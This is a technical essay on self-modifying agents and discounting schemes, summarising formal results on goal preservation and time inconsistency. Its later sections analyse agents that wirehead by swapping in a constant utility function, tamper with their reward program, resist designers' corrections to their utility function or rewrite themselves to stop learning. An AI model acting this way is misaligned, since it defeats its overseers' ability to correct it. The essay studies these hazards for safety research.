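# Discounting the future when an agent can rewrite itself

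## Agents that can rewrite themselves, and what it means to discount

In the theory of rational agents, an agent is anything that chooses actions by how well it expects them to turn out. A self-modifying agent can also change the rule it uses to choose them. The usual example is a program that edits its own source code, but a robot that plugs itself into a terminal and patches its software also counts. The modification can also be accidental, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

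Discounting means giving utility less weight the later it arrives. Paul Samuelson introduced the standard version into economics in 1937, and computer scientists now use it routinely. It matters for an agent that can rewrite itself because the benefits and harms of a rewrite come later. To decide whether to replace its own rule, the agent has to compare whole futures, and its choice can depend on how much weight it gives to the distant parts.

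### The model

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that can rewrite itself, with time running in discrete steps. At each step the agent acts, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. The agent also has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation given the history and the action.

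Because a policy covers every history in advance, learning does not count as rewriting it. An agent that plays badly in its first hundred games and well in its next hundred may have followed a single policy that maps short histories to bad moves and long histories to good ones. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm whose behaviour changes with experience even though its policy, in their sense, stays the same.

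Rewriting enters through the action, which has two parts:

action at step t = (move in the world, policy for step t + 1)

At step 1, the initial policy outputs a move and the policy for step 2. After an observation arrives, the step 2 policy uses the history to output its own move and the policy for step 3, and so on. An agent that wants to stay the same selects its current policy again at each step. After a rewrite, the successor policy determines the agent's moves, so a correct forecast of the future has to use the successor's choices rather than the old policy's.

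The agent selects a policy by its name, for instance a string of program code. There are always more policies than names, so the agent cannot select some policies. Everitt and colleagues show that their results hold despite this.

An agent might instead rewrite its utility function or its discounting scheme. These changes alter behaviour indirectly, because the successor then acts on new aims. The policy version of the model loses little by comparison, because any policy in the ordinary setting maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns the maximum value whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes.

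Two quantities describe what the agent cares about. Instantaneous utility is the utility of a single time step, and it lies between 0 and 1 (any other fixed bounds can be rescaled to these). Value is the expected weighted sum of instantaneous utilities from a given moment on, where the probabilities come from the agent's belief.

Everitt and colleagues add a restriction called modification-independence, under which utility and observations depend on what the agent does in the world and not on the rewrites themselves. Two histories with the same moves and observations have the same utility, even if the agent rewrote itself in only one of them. This rules out a utility function that simply penalizes self-modification. Designers could try such a penalty, but some rewrites are useful, such as a faster program that makes essentially the same choices, and it would be hard to write a utility function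 that permits only those.

The half of the assumption that concerns observations is more restrictive than it looks. Everitt and colleagues call it mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) similarly assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. Both assumptions exclude worlds in which other agents inspect the code and react to what they find. Modification-independence also excludes rewrites that use up energy or time the agent needed for something else.

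The model also lets the agent install any policy that has a name, at any step, without fail. No real system has that power, and Everitt and colleagues say that they overestimate it on purpose. If an agent with complete freedom refrains from harmful rewrites, the guarantee also covers agents with fewer opportunities. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, adopt the same model and defend it as a worst case.

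A finding that an unrestricted agent is safe applies to more limited agents more reliably than a finding that it is unsafe. If an analysis finds a ruinous rewrite for the unrestricted agent, a more limited agent may be safe because it can't make that particular rewrite. But Tětek and colleagues warn against relying on this, because an agent in a complex environment may, given enough time, turn a small ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one.

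### Geometric discounting

The most common weighting scheme uses a single number, the discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of utility by γ. Writing u_t for the instantaneous utility of step t, the agent's total is

u_1 + γ·u_2 + γ²·u_3 + … = the sum over all t of γ^(t−1)·u_t

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, utility at step 1 counts in full, utility at step 2 is multiplied by 0.99, and utility at step 3 by about 0.98. No step can contribute more than its weight, so an agent with perfect utility at every step forever gets the largest possible total, the sum of the weights S = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … Everything after the leading 1 is 0.99 times the whole series, so S = 1 + 0.99·S, which gives S = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

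The weight halves after n steps, where 0.99^n = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69. Utility at step 70 counts about half as much as utility now, and utility at step 139 counts about a quarter as much.

The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 when γ = 0.99. This is a rule of thumb, and later steps still count. The first 100 steps hold about 63% of the total weight and the first 300 about 95%. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions an interpretation in which the agent counts all utility equally while it lives, cares nothing for what comes after its death, and dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, it has a 1% chance of dying per step and an expected life of 100 steps. Small changes in γ shift the horizon a long way, from 10 steps at 0.9 to 1,000 at 0.999.

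*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) applies this in a small simulation. The agent knew its environment completely. At every step it could take a reward of 4 or continue along a path that gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 at the sixth. With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent always took the 4 and collected 792 over 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always waited and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, which the researchers thought was probably because its approximate search could not reliably distinguish two nearly equal options.

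Everitt and colleagues point out that, with geometric weights, everything from step t onwards can together change the total by at most γ^(t−1)/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and t = 1001, this is about 0.0043. Seen from step 1, all the steps after the first thousand are together worth less than 0.5% of one good step today.

Tětek and colleagues, however, measure value from the present step, which always has weight 1, so an agent that reaches step 1001 again has up to 100 units of value ahead of it. Measured from step 1, the same stretch of future was worth at most 0.0043.

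### Deadlines and moving windows

Geometric weights shrink but never reach zero, whereas two other schemes have a sharp cutoff. A fixed deadline counts all steps up to a calendar date T equally and ignores later ones. A moving window counts only steps within a constant distance of the present, so its cutoff moves forward with time. Lattimore and Hutter call these fixed lifetime and constant horizon, and they note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth, which amounts to a moving window.

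The table gives the weight of each of five future steps under each scheme, with γ = 0.99, a deadline at step 12 and a 12-step window. The present step always has weight 1.

| Scheme | Seen from | Step 10 | Step 12 | Step 13 | Step 21 | Step 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | step 1 | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.818 | 0.810 |
| Geometric | step 10 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.895 | 0.886 |
| Fixed deadline | step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
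| Fixed deadline | step 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving window | step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving window | step 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At step 1, the deadline and the window cover the same steps. By step 10, the agent with the deadline cares about only three steps, counting the present one. The agent with the window now also cares about steps 13 to 21, to which it gave no weight at step 1.

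The geometric weights also change between the two rows, but all in the same proportion. Step 13 counts 0.99 times as much as step 12 in both rows, and multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of options. Unlike the moving window, geometric discounting and the fixed deadline are therefore time-consistent, meaning that later versions of the agent rank the remaining options as earlier versions did.

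Geometric weights make it easier to prove things about agents that rewrite themselves. Value now equals utility now plus γ times the expected value at the next step, so one short equation links the agent to its successor. Hibbard begins with an arbitrary weighting function but switches to a constant γ for self-modification to keep that equation simple.

### Whether it rewrites, whether that does harm, and whether it should discount

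Three questions are easy to confuse: whether an agent will rewrite itself, whether the rewrite harms its current goal, and whether the agent should discount at all. A numerical example shows how they differ. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 must install one of two successors. The steady one earns 0.5 at every step forever. The sprinter earns 1 at each of its first 70 steps and nothing afterwards. The steady one has a value of 50 measured from its first step, and the sprinter has a value of 100·(1 − 0.99^70), or about 50.5, measured the same way.

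So the agent installs the sprinter. This doesn't harm its present goal, because that goal includes the discount weights, and the sprinter scores slightly higher under them. Without the weights, the steady successor's total catches up at step 140 and pulls further ahead from then on. Anyone who regards that as a loss is objecting to the discount factor, since the rewriting did exactly what it called for.

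The rover that wrecks its computer on a rock has modified itself and damaged its goal, provided its discounting gives the rest of the mission any weight. Self-modification can also be harmless, as when a program switches to faster code that produces the same choices.

Some of the usual reasons for discounting treat γ as a computational convenience, and others treat it as a statement about what matters. Lamont and colleagues observe that a discount function lets the designer decide how far-sighted the agent is and keeps the sum of rewards finite. Tětek and colleagues cite the limits of algorithms and growing uncertainty about the future, but concede that discounting fits badly with a concern for the long term. The agent maximises the same sum whichever reason is given, so its behaviour cannot show whether the sum was the right one.

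### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known informal answer to what a rational agent will do to itself. He argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

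Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the plainest version of the argument. A system chooses actions for their effect on its goal, and one action it can take is to change its own software. This action is unusually far-reaching because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A better algorithm improves performance from then on, but even a subtle change to the goal means that later versions will work for something else. The system has to judge that prospect by its current goal, which the change would serve poorly. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the prompting of an arsonist. The changed agent would be satisfied with burning books, but the agent deciding whether to change still loves them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot that resists a new utility function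 that also rewards checkers, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allows some exceptions to his argument. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, so that altering the copy is the goal. The copy might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. An agent in a conflict might visibly make itself want revenge, even to its own detriment, in order to deter attackers. His later statement adds bargains: a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals rather than be destroyed. In each case, the rewrite itself changes either the utility or how the world responds. Modification-independence rules out both effects, so these exceptions don't arise within the model.

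Omohundro speaks of the agent's entire future but attaches no date or weights to it. His chess robot wants as many wins as possible, but he doesn't say whether a win next week counts as much as a win in a thousand years. Whatever the date and weights, a successor with another goal is no improvement by the robot's present goal, but how strongly the robot should resist depends on them. If γ is 0.99 and the new utility function takes over at step 1001, the robot at step 1 stands to lose at most 0.0043. If the robot has a deadline at step 12, it has no reason to care what game its successor plays at step 13.

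## Why a perfect optimiser gains nothing by rewriting itself

Two later papers turned Omohundro's informal argument for goal preservation into proofs. Both assume an agent that always attains the best value available to it. Suppose such an agent rewrites itself ten times. After every history, one of its versions picks a move. Listing the move picked after each history gives a single policy that never rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that, given modification-independence, this fixed policy has the same value as the chain of rewrites. Rewriting therefore can't achieve a higher value than the best fixed policy, so an agent that starts with that policy gains nothing by replacing it.

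This relies on the model's generous assumption that working out a move takes no time, so a faster program earns nothing extra. The agent in the earlier example did well to install the sprinter only because it had to hand over control to one of two successors.

The agent might still rewrite itself because it sees no loss in doing so, or because it forecasts its future wrongly and expects a gain.

### Hibbard's proposition

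Hibbard writes the value of a policy π after a history h as

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = (a′, π′)

Here a′ is the move that π makes after h, and π′ is the policy it installs for the next step. The term v(π′, ha′) averages over the observations that might follow the move, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one to be. Hibbard's agent, π*, always picks the move and next policy that together have the highest value.

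His Proposition 4 is that π* always installs itself. It has three assumptions:

- The discount factor γ is constant.
- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study environments that can do both, where the agent's mortality becomes an issue.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that rewrites its code only after proving that the change helps, has the same rule. Hibbard finds it reasonable because an agent has no cause to go to the effort for no improvement.

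The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history h the agent makes the move a′ and installs a different policy π′. The agent switches only for a strict gain, so after ha′ the policy π′ must be worth more than π*. Both values are averages over the next observation, so π′ must be worth more after at least one observation. Let h′ be the history up to and including that observation.

At h′, the value of each policy is u(h′) plus γ times the value of the pair it picks next. If π′ were worth more than π* at h′, subtracting u(h′) from both values and dividing by γ would show that the pair π′ picks is worth more than the pair π* picks. This is impossible, because π* picks the best pair after every history.

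The division works for any positive γ, whether 0.5 or 0.999, as long as γ is the same at every step. Under a moving window, the agent at h and the agent at h′ may rank different pairs as best, so the argument fails.

Hibbard concludes that the agent will change neither its utility function nor its discount. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 will have to choose, at step 2, between 0.5 units of utility immediately and 1 unit ten steps later. It would take the 0.5, because the later unit would be worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A successor with γ = 0.99 would wait, because it would value the later unit at 0.99^10, or about 0.90. At step 1, the agent with γ = 0.9 values taking the 0.5 at 0.45 and waiting at 0.31, so it would lose by becoming more patient. An agent with γ = 0.99 would likewise lose by becoming less patient.

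Hibbard argues that the proposition doesn't stop the agent from improving its predictions. He says an agent can't assess a better model of the world by looking forward with the model it has. It has to learn the better model from its past observations, and his framework already includes that learning.

### Three ways of valuing a rewrite

Hibbard's result depends heavily on the rule that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Under that rule, even an agent that saw no difference between staying intact and wrecking itself would stay intact. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask what happens when an agent may break ties however it likes. They find that the answer depends on how the agent calculates value.

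They define three kinds of agent. In the formulas below, "now" marks the utility function or policy in force when the agent acts, and "next" marks the one its action installs. E is the expectation over the next observation, and V(π) is the value from the next step on under policy π.

hedonistic: E[u_next + γ·V(π_now)]

ignorant: E[u_now + γ·V(π_now)]

realistic: E[u_now + γ·V(π_next)]

The ignorant and realistic agents keep using their current utility function, u_now, to calculate V. The hedonistic agent evaluates each later step with the utility function it will have at that step.

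| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to choose later moves | Attitude to rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The successor | Avoids harmful rewrites |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the game state and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. The agent's utility is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

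The hedonistic agent types the command. Every later step then has a utility of 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest value any agent can have. More generally, Theorem 14 in the paper shows that always installing the constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever actions accompany it. The discount factor changes the total, which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99, but not the choice. In the worst case, the agent afterwards cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility and could be hard to stop. It might instead not mind being shut down, and Everitt and colleagues leave open which outcome to expect.

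The ignorant agent is indifferent between typing the command and not typing it, as long as its chess moves are the same either way. It assumes its present policy will choose every later move, so its forecast leaves out the effect of the rewrite. Theorem 15 proves this indifference in general. The danger is that the agent could damage itself by accident. Agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world typically have this flaw.

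The realistic agent foresees that a successor satisfied with any position would play worse chess. It judges this outcome by its current utility function, so it does not use the command.

### The induction behind Theorem 16

Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. Write Q_1(h, a) for the value of taking action a after history h, judged by the initial utility function u_1 and with the successors choosing the later moves. Suppose the initial policy π_1 is optimal after every history. Then, for every step t and every history h that the agent's successive versions can produce,

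Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h))

In words, the version in charge at step t does exactly as well as the original would have done in its place.

The proof is by induction on time steps. At step 1 the original agent is in charge, and it acts optimally by assumption. Now suppose the version in charge at step t acts optimally, choosing a move a and a successor π_next. Suppose also that π_next would act suboptimally after some observation e′.

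The agent could have made the same move a and installed π_1 instead. Under modification-independence, both actions lead to the same observations with the same probabilities, and to the same utility at step t. After every observation, π_1 does at least as well as π_next, and after e′ it does strictly better. So

E[u_1 + γ·V_1(π_next)] < E[u_1 + γ·V_1(π_1)]

The left side is the value of the action the agent took, and the right side is the value of one it could have taken. The action it took was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So π_next must act optimally after every observation, and the same argument applies at step t + 1.

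If e′ is the only observation after which π_next falls short, the gap between the two sides is

γ × (probability of e′) × (shortfall after e′)

With γ = 0.99, a probability of 0.001 and a shortfall of 2, the gap is 0.00198. A perfect optimiser rejects the successor even over a gap this small. An agent that tolerates small errors might accept it, and for such an agent the size of γ matters.

Hibbard's result shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, and shows that any rewrite it makes is harmless as measured by u_1. Everitt and colleagues consider this more relevant to safety, because designers want to know that things can't go wrong, and Hibbard's result shows only that they can go right. They also note that Hibbard's statement holds even for ignorant agents, which may destroy themselves for no reason.

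### Whether the horizon matters

Tětek and colleagues remark in a footnote that these results hold for any time horizon or discounting, "by simple utility scaling". They don't spell out the scaling, but it is easy for a fixed deadline T. We multiply the utility of each step t up to T by γ^(T−t) and set the utility of every later step to 0, which keeps all utilities between 0 and 1. Geometric discounting then multiplies the utility of step t by γ^(t−1), so every step up to T has a total weight of γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.99 and a deadline at step 12, that weight is about 0.895. A deadline requires equal weight on every step up to T, so Theorem 16 carries over.

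A direct proof is more informative, because it shows what γ was contributing. Let M_t(h) be the most utility that an agent unable to rewrite itself can expect from steps t to T, after a history h of moves and observations. Nothing counts after the deadline, so M_{T+1} = 0. For earlier steps,

M_t(h) = the maximum over moves a of E[u_t + M_{t+1}(hae)]

where u_t is the utility of step t and e is the observation that follows the move. There are finitely many moves, so a best one exists.

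An agent that can rewrite itself can't expect more than M_t(h) from step t on. This is true at step T + 1, where no utility is left to gain. Suppose it is true at step t + 1. At step t, the agent picks a move and a successor. The successor doesn't affect the utility of step t, and it can expect at most M_{t+1} from step t + 1 on. The agent's total from step t on is therefore at most E[u_t + M_{t+1}], which is at most M_t(h). By backward induction, the bound holds at every step.

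To attain M_t(h), the agent must make a best move and install a successor that attains M_{t+1} after every observation with positive probability. A successor that falls short after even one of these observations lowers the total, so a perfect optimiser won't install it. This is the fixed-deadline version of Theorem 16. The proof doesn't use γ and works for any fixed deadline, however distant.

Suppose, for example, that the deadline is step 3 and the agent can earn either 0 or 1 at each step. The highest totals it can earn from steps 1, 2 and 3 onward are 3, 2 and 1. At step 1, the agent won't install a successor that would earn 0 at step 3, because that would reduce the total to 2. At step 3, it may install any successor, because the successor would act only after the deadline, when rewards no longer count.

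The theorem remains true after the deadline, but only because every policy is worth 0 there, so it doesn't protect anyone who cares about step 4. Similarly, if a single step in the middle had no weight, the agent could accept a successor that threw away that step's utility, as long as utility didn't fall at any other step. To rule out avoidable losses at every later step, each of those steps must have positive weight. Geometric discounting ensures this whenever γ is above 0. At γ = 0, an agent that measures value afresh at each step would accept any successor, and Theorem 16 would fail.

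Both proofs also require value to be finite. With a deadline the total can't exceed T, and with geometric discounting it can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). If the agent summed rewards over an endless future without discounting, a policy that earns 1 at every step and one that wastes every tenth step would both have an infinite total. The strict inequality in the induction would then fail, so the agent would have no reason to reject the wasteful successor.

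An endless future raises a further problem because it has no last step from which to work backwards. The forward induction starts from an optimal policy, so Everitt and colleagues have to show that one exists. They do this by combining an existence theorem from Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013) with what they call the continuity of utility. Continuity means that two futures that agree for long enough have nearly equal totals, because geometric weights leave little for the later steps to add.

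An argument of this kind starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the upper limit. With finitely many moves and observations, there are only finitely many ways to act at step 1, so infinitely many policies in the sequence agree there. Infinitely many of those also agree at step 2, and so on. A policy that follows the agreed choices at every step matches, up to any given step, policies with values as close to the limit as one likes. Steps far enough in the future make almost no difference to a policy's value, so the value of this policy reaches the limit.

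Lattimore and Hutter require the value still to come to shrink to zero over time, at a rate that holds for all policies together. An earlier version of their paper required this only of each policy separately, but one of their examples shows that this isn't enough. An agent can claim a prize once, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on while it waits. Each policy meets the weaker requirement, because the agent gains nothing more after claiming the prize, and nothing at all if it never claims it. Without discounting, however, waiting one more step always yields a larger prize, so no policy is best. With γ = 0.99, steps 9 and 10 tie as the best times to claim.

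The footnote is right for every fixed deadline and every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Its reasoning doesn't cover weights such as 1/t², which shrink more slowly than any geometric series, because no constant factor would fit the rescaled utilities between 0 and 1. The theorem still holds for these weights, since the forward induction needs only that they be positive and have a finite sum. But the footnote is too broad as a claim about any discounting, since that would include moving windows and infinite futures in which every step has full weight.

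### Surely or almost surely

Tětek and colleagues also correct Theorem 16. They derive the corrected theorem by setting the permitted error to zero in their own result about imperfect agents. After any history, the original policy would do at least as well as the version in charge, but averaged over histories, the version in charge does at least as well as the original. The two must therefore do equally well "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, whereas Everitt and colleagues claim equality after every history. Tětek and colleagues write that a counterexample to the stronger claim is easy to find, but they don't give one.

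Both papers assume that the agent's belief has full support, meaning that every observation has a positive probability after every history and action. Any finite series of observations then has a positive probability too, because its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. If equality failed after even one history that the agent could reach, it would therefore fail with positive probability, so "almost surely" and "surely" are equivalent here under this assumption. Without it, a perfect optimiser might install a successor that acts disastrously after an observation to which the agent assigns probability 0, since this would not lower the expected value.

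The correction does matter for an agent that completely rules out some observation. If that observation occurs anyway, the theorem places no limit on what the agent's successor does next.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 16 applies only to histories that the agent's own actions can produce. A later version of the agent may contain terrible instructions for situations it would never bring about, but Everitt and colleagues note that these instructions should never affect what the agent does. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how, and they regard relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

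The theorem doesn't rule out other ways of cheating. The chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might change the chessboard program so that it receives a high reward without winning. The observations its utility function depends on would then no longer show whether it had won.

Even when the theorem applies, its result may be unwelcome. If the designers made a mistake in u_1 and want to correct it, the agent will resist, because a corrected successor would do worse by the standard of u_1. As with Omohundro's chess robot, discounting limits how much the agent would lose, but as long as there is any loss, a perfect optimiser prefers to prevent the correction.

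A similar problem arises for agents designed to learn their goals. If learning works by replacing u_1 with something better as evidence comes in, a realistic agent will want to rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the replacement by u_1, just as it would judge a correction from outside.

Exploration is also at risk. An agent that always takes the action it believes to be best may try too few alternatives and keep false beliefs about the world. Designers can counter this by making it sometimes act at random, or on a hypothesis drawn at random from those it considers possible. Either remedy typically lowers expected utility as the agent calculates it. The initial policy is then not optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Some exploration raises expected utility, but Lattimore and Hutter point out that under geometric discounting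 an agent has no incentive to explore beyond a certain amount, because the benefits of the extra knowledge come too late to count for much.

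## Discount schemes that disagree with themselves over time

The proofs about perfect optimisers assume that later versions of the agent rank the remaining options the same way earlier versions did. Some discount schemes break this assumption, and an agent that uses one can gain by rewriting itself even if it never makes a mistake.

The problem comes from economics. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods and can reconsider the plan later. Strotz showed that the person will generally abandon the plan even if everything turns out as he expected.

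People can come to disagree with their earlier plans because they weight pleasures by how far away they are. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on September 26. A person might value it highly because that is his birthday, which is as good a reason in January as in August. But if the weight depends on how far off the date is, it changes as the date approaches. If the weights of different dates change in different proportions, his ranking of plans can change.

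### A preference reversal

The simplest form of hyperbolic discounting gives utility a weight of 1/(1 + delay). With delay in days, the weight falls to a half after one day and a third after two, but barely changes between day 100 and day 101. Suppose that on day 10 an agent will choose between 10 units of utility that day and 15 units on day 15. (Dividing both by 15 would bring them within the usual bounds of 0 and 1.)

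| Judged on | 10 units on day 10 | 15 units on day 15 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.909 | 0.938 | Wait for the 15 |
| Day 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Day 2 | 1.111 | 1.071 | Take the 10 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 2.5 | Take the 10 |

The agent on day 0 wants to wait, but it can predict that on day 10 it will take the 10 units. It would therefore give up as much as 0.028 units of utility today to make its successor wait. It has to act quickly, because by day 2 it would give up as much as 0.040 to make its successor take the 10 units instead. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, the 15 units are worth 1.43 times as much as the 10 on every day up to day 10, so the agent never has a reason to bind its successor.

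People show the same kind of reversal. Lattimore and Hutter cite research in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Economists often use hyperbolic weights to describe such choices. Uncertainty about the risk of dying can produce weights of a similar shape.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, which starts from a policy that is optimal after every history by the agent's present standard. An agent that recalculates its best choice each day, using weights measured from that day, doesn't have such a policy. Its rule is "do what looks best from here", and it can see on day 0 that this rule will lead it to make the wrong choice on day 10. Replacing the rule with "do what looked best on day 0" is a rewrite, worth 0.028 here.

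### Which schemes are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter describe a discount scheme by a table of weights that they call a discount matrix. Column k lists the weights the agent uses at step k, and d^k_t is the weight it then gives to step t. They prove that a scheme is time-consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k

A discount scheme is consistent over time exactly when each column of weights is a multiple of the first over the remaining steps. Such a multiple leaves the ranking of options unchanged, which proves one direction. For the other direction, an agent must choose between a reward at one step and a reward at a later step, with sizes that make it indifferent at step 1. If the scheme is consistent, the agent must still be indifferent at step k, so the ratio between the two weights must be the same at both times.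 This holds for every pair of remaining steps, so the columns are proportional. In the hyperbolic example, the ratio of day 15's weight to day 10's is 11/16 on day 0 but 1/6 on day 10, so the scheme is inconsistent.

The theorem also shows how to build a consistent scheme. The designer assigns any weight to each calendar date, and the agent keeps using those weights. A fixed deadline is one example. A moving window is inconsistent. With the 12-step window from the earlier table, step 13 has a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 10, so the weights used at step 10 are not a multiple of those used at step 1.

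This appears to conflict with a claim that is common in the literature. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, for instance, credits Strotz with showing that geometric discounting with a constant factor is the only time-consistent discount function. But Strotz's result is about weights that depend on delay alone. Write w_n for the weight of a delay of n steps. At step 1, the agent gives steps 2 and 3 the weights w_1 and w_2. At step 2, it gives them w_0 and w_1. Consistency requires

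w_2 / w_1 = w_1 / w_0

and the same argument applies to each later pair. Every weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by the same number, which is geometric discounting, or no discounting at all if the number is 1.

This result does not cover a fixed deadline, because a deadline's weights depend on the date. With a deadline at step 12, utility three steps away counts in full at step 5 and for nothing at step 10. The claim about geometric discounting therefore holds for schemes based on delay alone, but not for discount schemes in general. It also requires a constant γ, as Hibbard's proof did, because an agent that applies 0.9 to its whole future today and 0.99 tomorrow will disagree with itself.

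### A prize that the agent never claims

Lattimore and Hutter use the growing prize from the previous section, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and so on, to show how much damage a moving window can do. Suppose the window covers the present step and the next one. At step 1, the agent can take 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and gets nothing.

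An agent with a deadline at step 12 would wait until step 12 and collect 12/13. The agent with the window has a best plan at every step, unlike an agent that doesn't discount, but it drops each plan one step later.

Game-playing programs with a moving window still seem to do well. Lattimore and Hutter suggest this is because few strategic games have rewards arranged like the growing prize.

They also prove that a nearly consistent scheme can do only a little harm. They measure harm as the value of the best plan at step 1 minus the value of what the agent will actually do, both judged by the weights of step 1. The bound on this loss adds up the changes in the weights from each step to the next, together with the overall change from the first set of weights to the last. For example, suppose an agent uses geometric weights with γ = 0.99 but ignores everything beyond a window of N steps. For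 N = 1,000, the bound is less than 0.01 units out of a possible total of nearly 100. For N = 100, it is about 46 out of a possible 63. The window therefore has to be several times longer than the agent's effective horizon for the theorem to offer much protection.

### Naive, sophisticated and binding agents

Strotz thought people respond to their own inconsistency in three ways. Some don't notice it and keep abandoning their plans. Others see it coming and bind themselves. A third group sees it coming but can't bind themselves, so they choose the best plan they will actually carry out. Economists now call the first group naive and the other two sophisticated. Here, "sophisticated" will mean only an agent that foresees the change but can't bind itself.

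An example from Lattimore and Hutter separates the three. At step 1, the agent gives steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. The agent can take 4 units of reward at step 1 and finish, or take 1 unit and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 units at step 2 and finish, or take 1 unit at step 2 and 3 more at step 3.

Judged at step 1, the patient choice gives a total of 2·1 + 1·1 + 2·3 = 9, against 5 for the impatient one. At step 2, however, the impatient choice is worth 3·3 = 9 and the patient one 3·1 + 1·3 = 6, so an agent that is free to reconsider will make the impatient choice.

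| Agent | What it does | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Value by step 1's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continues, intending to be patient, then changes its mind | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 4 units, because it foresees the change of mind | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Binding | Continues and fixes the patient choice in advance | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

A sophisticated agent would give up as much as 1 unit of value for the power to bind itself. The naive agent would gain 4 units from the same power but would give up nothing for it, because it expects to be patient anyway. So inconsistency gives an agent a motive to rewrite itself only if the agent can foresee that inconsistency.

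Lamont and colleagues observed naive behaviour in their simulation. At one setting of the hyperbolic weights, the agent planned at every step to take the immediate reward of 4 once more and then start waiting for the 1,000. It departed from its plan 200 times in 200 steps and never reached the larger reward. With geometric weights, it did not depart from its plan at any setting. The simulation is less informative about which hyperbolic agents will procrastinate, because the agent became more patient as the researchers raised a parameter that should have made it less patient according to their own formula.

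Strotz gives two examples of people binding themselves: joining savings clubs with poor returns, and his own choice to receive his nine-month salary over twelve months. He thought that people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also pay to keep their options open.

Lesmana and Pun (2021) make a similar case for artificial agents in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*. A plan fixed at the start can go badly wrong if events differ from what the agent expected, and longer plans carry more risk. They give the example of an agent that learns while acting on someone's behalf, whose plans should stay open to revision.

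This objection is weaker against an agent that binds itself to a policy. A policy gives an action for every history, so it can prescribe different actions for good news and bad news. The objection still applies if the agent's beliefs leave out something important, or if it can't compute a good action for every history in advance. Lesmana and Pun also note that the best binding plan can be hard to find. The usual shortcut, solving the last step first and working backwards, relies on later versions of the agent agreeing with earlier ones about what is best.

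### Games between successive versions

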